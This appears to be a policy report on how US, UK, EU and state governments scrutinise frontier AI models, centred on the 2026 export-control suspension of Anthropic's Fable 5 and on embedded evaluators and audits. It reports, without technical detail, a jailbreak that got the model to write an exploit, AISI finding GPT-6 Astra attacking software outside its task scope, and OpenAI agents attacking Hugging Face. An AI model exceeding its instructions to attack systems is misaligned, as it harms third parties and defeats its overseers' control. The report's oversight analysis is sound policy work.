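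Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign staff. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5.

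The suspension of Fable 5 and the ban on giving Anthropic's newest models to foreign nationals were one event. Lutnick's order covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains. Later reports can make the ban sound like a separate measure. In September, for example, Business Standard mentioned it without the suspension in a story about the White House asking companies to withhold models from AISI, which was a separate request made three months after the ban.

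The administration and Anthropic disagree about who was being unreasonable. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. These accounts are compatible, since the administration could have asked for a fix to a weakness that Anthropic considered minor.

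### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. Such letters let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence, without first making a public rule. BIS had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Anthropic case as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

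The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

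It is unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. People who use Fable 5 over the internet send questions and get answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers or its cloud partners' servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

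The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model eventually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. When a company gives a program to a foreign national inside the US, the rules treat that as an export only if the company hands over the source code. They exempt the version that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

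The letter's geographic scope was also odd, because it covered every foreign person in the world, while the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

The department's legal position was probably strongest on foreign employees who handle a model's weights, the smallest group the order affected, because they receive the technology itself. A control on weights could therefore apply to a model used only inside the company, whereas the 30-day window cannot apply if the developer plans no release. But the company could still let staff who were American citizens or permanent residents use the model.

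### Did government testing prompt the order?

Government testing before the launch did not prompt it. Anthropic said that the US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, but Axios' source said only that the government had known the launch date and had not objected.

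Officials did carry out some kind of check after Amazon's call. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that a White House official told Politico they had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the Commerce Department, CAISI, assessed models. That does not establish that CAISI examined Amazon's report before Lutnick signed the letter, which it would have had about a day to do.

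Officials may have had another reason. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained Mythos. That reason fits the letter's stated concern about foreign military intelligence better than a jailbreak of the public model does. Testing a model's abilities would not reveal who was using it.

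There is also a dispute about how much Amazon found. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

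An official could reasonably reply that the same method might have got further with more effort, since the model behind the safeguards was exceptionally good at hacking. But Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the concern, and the two sides had not agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, so pre-release testing could have worked perfectly and still not prevented the argument.

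Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how its own products are judged, but even a biased standard, if published, would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about instead of each other's attitude.

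### How the suspension ended

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

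In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could still reimpose the restrictions, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

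CAISI's role was clearer when the order ended than when it began. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment included the old safeguards, it undermines the case for the order. But the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI concluded.

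Government testers gained from the dispute, though so far only in promises. While trying to get its main product back on sale, Anthropic said it would give them expanded early access to its most capable models and the accompanying safeguards, technical staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research.

Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any requirement for such approval.

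### Pressure after the order

The government still influenced who got Mythos 5 after it lifted the legal controls. Anthropic restored access only for a set of US organisations, and said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other partners in the US and abroad. In April the company had itself chosen the partners for Claude Mythos Preview. By July it was discussing a similar list with officials who had lifted the licence requirement but could reimpose it.

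At the House hearing, a member asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. This is consistent with section 3(c), because the tools come from another law. A company deciding whether to join the voluntary framework therefore has to consider that BIS might restrict its model if it refuses.

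Federal contracts also give officials leverage. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive it publicly. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend the designation in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, while a federal judge paused it with a preliminary injunction. That dispute began over military use of the company's models, not over a test result. But when Lutnick acted in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. It is hard to know how much of the pressure on Anthropic was about Fable 5 rather than the company itself.

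The government's say over who counts as a trusted partner may matter more in everyday business, since a developer wants its best customers on the list. On 2 September, a day after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only, Lutnick said the administration now trusted the company, which had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

### Limits that developers set themselves

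Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because it thought the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. It reached this view before AISI published its test results and before Executive Order 14409 existed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own internal tests. Both companies attribute these decisions to their own judgement, although government testers may have influenced them privately.

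On 26 June OpenAI said it had shown the government what its new GPT-5.6 models could do and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step and said such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Two weeks earlier, an administration official had told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Either officials thought GPT-5.6 had caught up with Mythos, or they had become concerned about less capable models too. OpenAI explained that it was helping the administration develop a repeatable process for future releases, and did not mention a bad test result.

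It is harder to say what part government findings played when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with restricted cyber features. AISI had tested the model before release and found that it sometimes attacked software outside the scope of its task. Restricting what customers can ask the model to hack addresses deliberate misuse rather than a model exceeding its instructions, though it may reduce both. American officials may also have helped choose who got fuller access, since the government's letters clearing trusted partners for covered models continue until 17 September. None of this shows that a government test caused the restriction, and OpenAI already had strong reasons to be careful after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

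### What AISI can do under British law

AISI can test the models that developers give it, advise the developers, brief ministers and publish its findings. No Act of Parliament lets it demand a model, order a developer to fix one, restrict who gets it or delay its launch. A developer could receive an alarming report from AISI and still release the model unchanged in Britain without breaching any legal duty to AISI. Other British regulators have powers over some uses of AI. The data protection regulator, for example, can fine a company for misusing personal information, but it can't fine one merely because AISI thinks its model is too good at hacking.

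AISI does have some influence, because a company preparing to sell a model to banks would not want an AISI account of how the model attacked other people's software.

The Fable 5 case shows how little control this gives Britain over an American model. AISI had helped to test the model's safeguards before launch. Acting on a report from an American company, the US then restricted access for every foreign person, including British civil servants. If AISI found a serious danger in an American model and the developer would not listen, AISI's best chance of getting the model withdrawn might be to persuade the US government.

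### Advice, or power without rules

Critics can call the same arrangements toothless or overbearing. The first criticism is accurate in that CAISI and AISI have access to models but no legal powers, so they can only give advice. Both governments tested Fable 5 before its release, but neither had agreed with Anthropic on a test result that would block the release. Advice can still be useful, and a company is probably more candid with testers who cannot punish it.

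Others saw the June order as compulsory licensing without a licensing law. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that it was a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies "will not screw with the White House". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model.

This power is stronger than a licence in one respect, because officials can use it within hours and without publishing a standard, but it is less reliable. The Commerce Department acted only after Fable 5 had been available for three days, and on a legal theory that a court might have rejected. Its action worked only because Anthropic had foreign users and staff it could not quickly separate from everyone else. A licensing authority could have blocked the launch for everyone, including Americans.

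The evidence that the informal power is less accountable is much better. When a company applies for an ordinary export licence, the State, Defense and Energy Departments review the application. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter did not need their formal sign-off, and that the Anthropic order had not gone through an interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to all.

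CAISI and AISI have the test results but cannot stop a release. The officials who can stop one do not have to wait for a test or follow its result. CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the US disabled a model both governments had already reviewed, within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. A developer may therefore keep cooperating for fear of the consequences of refusing, even though a good test result does not protect it.

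In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined procedure if the government intends to switch models on and off. At the July hearing, Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

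## Which laws and proposals would make scrutiny binding or continuous?

No law in force in the US or UK requires a developer to give the government an unreleased model to test. California requires written summaries about models used inside a company, and the European Commission can demand access to models, though mostly those on the EU market. The nearest thing to continuous scrutiny is a private arrangement in which Anthropic and OpenAI have, since October 2026, let outside researchers work inside the companies on terms that no law requires.

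The table shows where each measure stood in December 2026 and which of the seven questions in the first section it would help with.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Legal right to information, reach to every model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Legal right to information |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Legal right to information, depth of access, power to act |
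| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Not passed | Legal right to information, depth of access, power to act |
| Bills to establish CAISI by statute | Not passed | Independence |
| British bill on the most powerful models | Promised in 2024, not passed | Probably legal right to information |
| Embedded evaluators | Working under voluntary agreements | Depth of access, continuity |
| White House Accord | Signed, not legally binding | Continuity |
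| Illinois's audit law | Enacted | Continuity |

### Summaries for California

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the chance that a model gets around the company's controls.

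These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and tell the office in writing. The section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the office to set up a confidential channel for the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. It is not publicly known whether any company has filed one.

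A company that fails to send a summary risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The bill originally set it at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. Legislators also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

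The summaries give a government some information about internal-only models, which none of the testing agreements clearly does. But they are filed quarterly, so a model could go from first internal use to release between two filings. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its release to partners. The office also receives only the company's conclusions, and its usual work is coordinating the response to earthquakes and wildfires, so it would have trouble spotting a weak assessment.

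California's most forceful action so far relies on older law. On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, citing public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found.

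Bonta also alleged that the full extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because the company had not been open about them. He made this claim as a lawyer in a contested case, but he is also the official who enforces SB 53, and he said he lacked this information more than ten months after the law took effect.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will apply to much the same companies. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's law closely, but it creates an office to receive the companies' reports within the state's Department of Financial Services, which is used to handling companies' confidential information and asking for more. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

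Both laws could lose much of their effect if Congress overrides state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act requires much more than summaries. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. They must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

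The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If the documents aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access through the developer's systems, including to source code. Afterwards it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect any trade secrets they learn. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power to evaluate a model.

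CAISI and AISI have no comparable powers. However, the Act applies to models placed on the EU market and exempts research and development before that point. The duty to notify can begin during training, so the Commission might learn of a model early, but only if the developer plans to offer it in the EU. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, which may have kept it outside the Act.

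A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to send the AI Office a report on each model around the time it goes on the market. They also agree to have outside evaluators test the model, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but can show that it does in another way.

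### Bills to make testing compulsory

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go further than any other American bill. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and provide the model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million a day.

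The tests would cover hacking ability and the danger of a model escaping human control or scheming against its operators. The department could run them in classified settings, and each developer would get a formal report on its model. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight.

The Energy Department is a sensible choice to test for weapons risks, because its laboratories already employ people who can assess a model's answers about nuclear weapons. It is a less obvious choice for scheming and loss of control, which the laboratories understand no better than anyone else. The bill's ban on release would not stop a company from using an untested model internally, although the duty to provide information would apply even before release. The bill had not passed by December 2026. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January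 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Congress has also considered establishing CAISI in law. In 2024, a House bill and a Senate bill would have done this for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Both passed committee but lapsed when that Congress ended, and neither would have made testing compulsory. Such a law would make the office harder to close or merge, and could make it more independent if it also gave the director a fixed term or required the office to publish results. Without such provisions, the White House could still tell CAISI not to disclose its findings, even if the office were permanent.

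In Britain, the government used the King's Speech of July 2024 to promise to seek suitable legislation on the companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The government has repeatedly delayed the bill. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

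The single regulator in the committee's broad bill could protect people from unfair automated decisions without testing any unreleased models. Kyle's narrow bill would directly address AISI's weakest point, which is that it has no right to access a model. But making the existing agreements binding would help only if they specify which models a company has to share.

### Evaluators inside the companies

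Even a compulsory pre-release test would come too late for dangers that arise while only the company is using a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and monitoring as on the model.

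In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work within AI companies, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

The negotiations were harder than these statements suggested. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared trade secrets would reach competitors. One idea was to have company staff watch evaluators work, and another was to bar an evaluator at one company from working at a second at the same time. Anthropic disputed part of this account, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval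 over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters report. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

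OpenAI named four evaluators a month later. Their assignments, with those at Anthropic, are as follows.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, employee-like access |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
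| Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Anthropic | Model tests, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Early stage, limited access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six staff for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Model behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks on site |
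| Goodfire, an AI research company | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI gives the evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and that Apollo will see some unreleased models. Government testers have rarely had such access, at least by their own accounts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will study models during training and internal use as well as in tests, and can explain publicly what its access did not allow it to do.

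Critics complained that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read staff Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This may well deter employees from raising safety concerns with the team. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

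Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves members of the evaluators' teams and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these terms mostly come from the announcements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the evaluators credible and their investigations valuable, but agrees that the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

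METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the standing access of a resident bank examiner. Apollo's four months of access and Transluce's six weeks are temporary, although either could lead to a permanent arrangement. Their six-person teams are also small for the amount of material. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. When METR and another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

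A small team can do better with a narrower job. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to prove or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. For example, if a company claims that its monitors cover every agent working on its code, a few people could look for agents that the monitors miss. Because the company would choose what to claim, evaluators would also need to report on the claims it had avoided making.

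Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a different problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator must be independent and hold no equity in the company it examines. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since a December 2025 agreement, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. METR depends less on Anthropic's business, but Anthropic still chose it.

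These evaluators report to the companies and, with redactions, to the public. The announced terms don't provide for sending their findings to a government. If METR saw something at Anthropic that was too sensitive to publish, no official would have a guaranteed right to read the full report. A law could fix this fairly simply by requiring the company to send the unredacted report to CAISI or a committee of Congress.

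### The White House Accord and outside audits

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more developers. Trump signed it on 29 September with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The one-page accord describes four layers of control: a company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee follow up the results. The risks it lists include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining unintended access to computer systems.

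An auditor under the Accord would mainly examine the company's controls, whereas CAISI examines its models. This would be a useful addition because many of the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed for weeks at companies that had monitoring. Because the Accord mentions training, an audit could also cover a model long before its release, or one that is never released.

But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement creates no legal duty or penalty, assigns no federal agency to check compliance and does not specify what the auditors must test. A company could comply with either a thorough investigation or a short review by a friendly consultant. The companies were still hiring auditors in December, so no report was available to judge. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

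Illinois law already requires outside audits. For a company that signed the Accord and is also covered by the Illinois law, the law matters more because the company cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient. But a compulsory audit still needs a trustworthy auditor. American public companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, and since 2002 a public board has inspected those auditors and can fine them. AI auditing has no equivalent body.

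### The case against compulsion

Compulsory testing could hold up useful products. A month of testing would take up more than two-fifths of the gap between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay would also affect hospitals and banks that want to use the newest model to find flaws in their own systems. A law could limit the delay by setting a deadline, after which the company may launch if officials have not objected. Embedded evaluators would also shorten it, since they can do much of the testing during training. But if the government has too few testers, a deadline will let models reach the public unexamined whenever several companies launch at once.

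Compulsion would also create more ways for secrets to leak, especially under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which would let the Energy Department demand a model's weights. That risk is a good argument against that clause, but a weaker one against compulsory access in general. METR uses Anthropic's hardware and Transluce works at OpenAI's offices, so neither needs to take a model away, and California collects only summaries. Evaluators can still take what they learn to a competitor, but so can the companies' own staff when they change jobs, and OpenAI's terms for evaluators include a cooling-off period.

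The worry about state control is harder to answer. A government that can block a model can punish a company it dislikes, reward one it favours, or keep the best hacking tools for its own agencies. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department prepare options that include nationalising AI that far exceeds human ability. Supporters of a statute can reply that the government already has this power, as it showed with Fable 5, and that a law could at least attach standards and a right of appeal. The strength of that reply depends on how the law is drafted. If Congress created a licence for AI models but left the export controls unchanged, officials would gain a second way to stop a release.

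Another obstacle is the shortage of people who can do the work. National Law Review points out that developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that rules prescribing every safeguard could soon be out of date. It therefore considers independent audits promising, because they can adapt as the technology changes. But independent auditors are also scarce. METR, for example, is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI and has been investigating incidents at both. If a law required a thorough audit of every developer next year, some companies would probably have to hire consultancies that also want to sell them other services.

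More money would help, and Congress could let CAISI charge the developers it tests, as the OCC charges the banks it supervises. Training enough good testers would still take years. A sensible law might therefore start with the right to see documents and records, since reviewing them takes fewer specialists than testing models, and add compulsory testing as staff became available.
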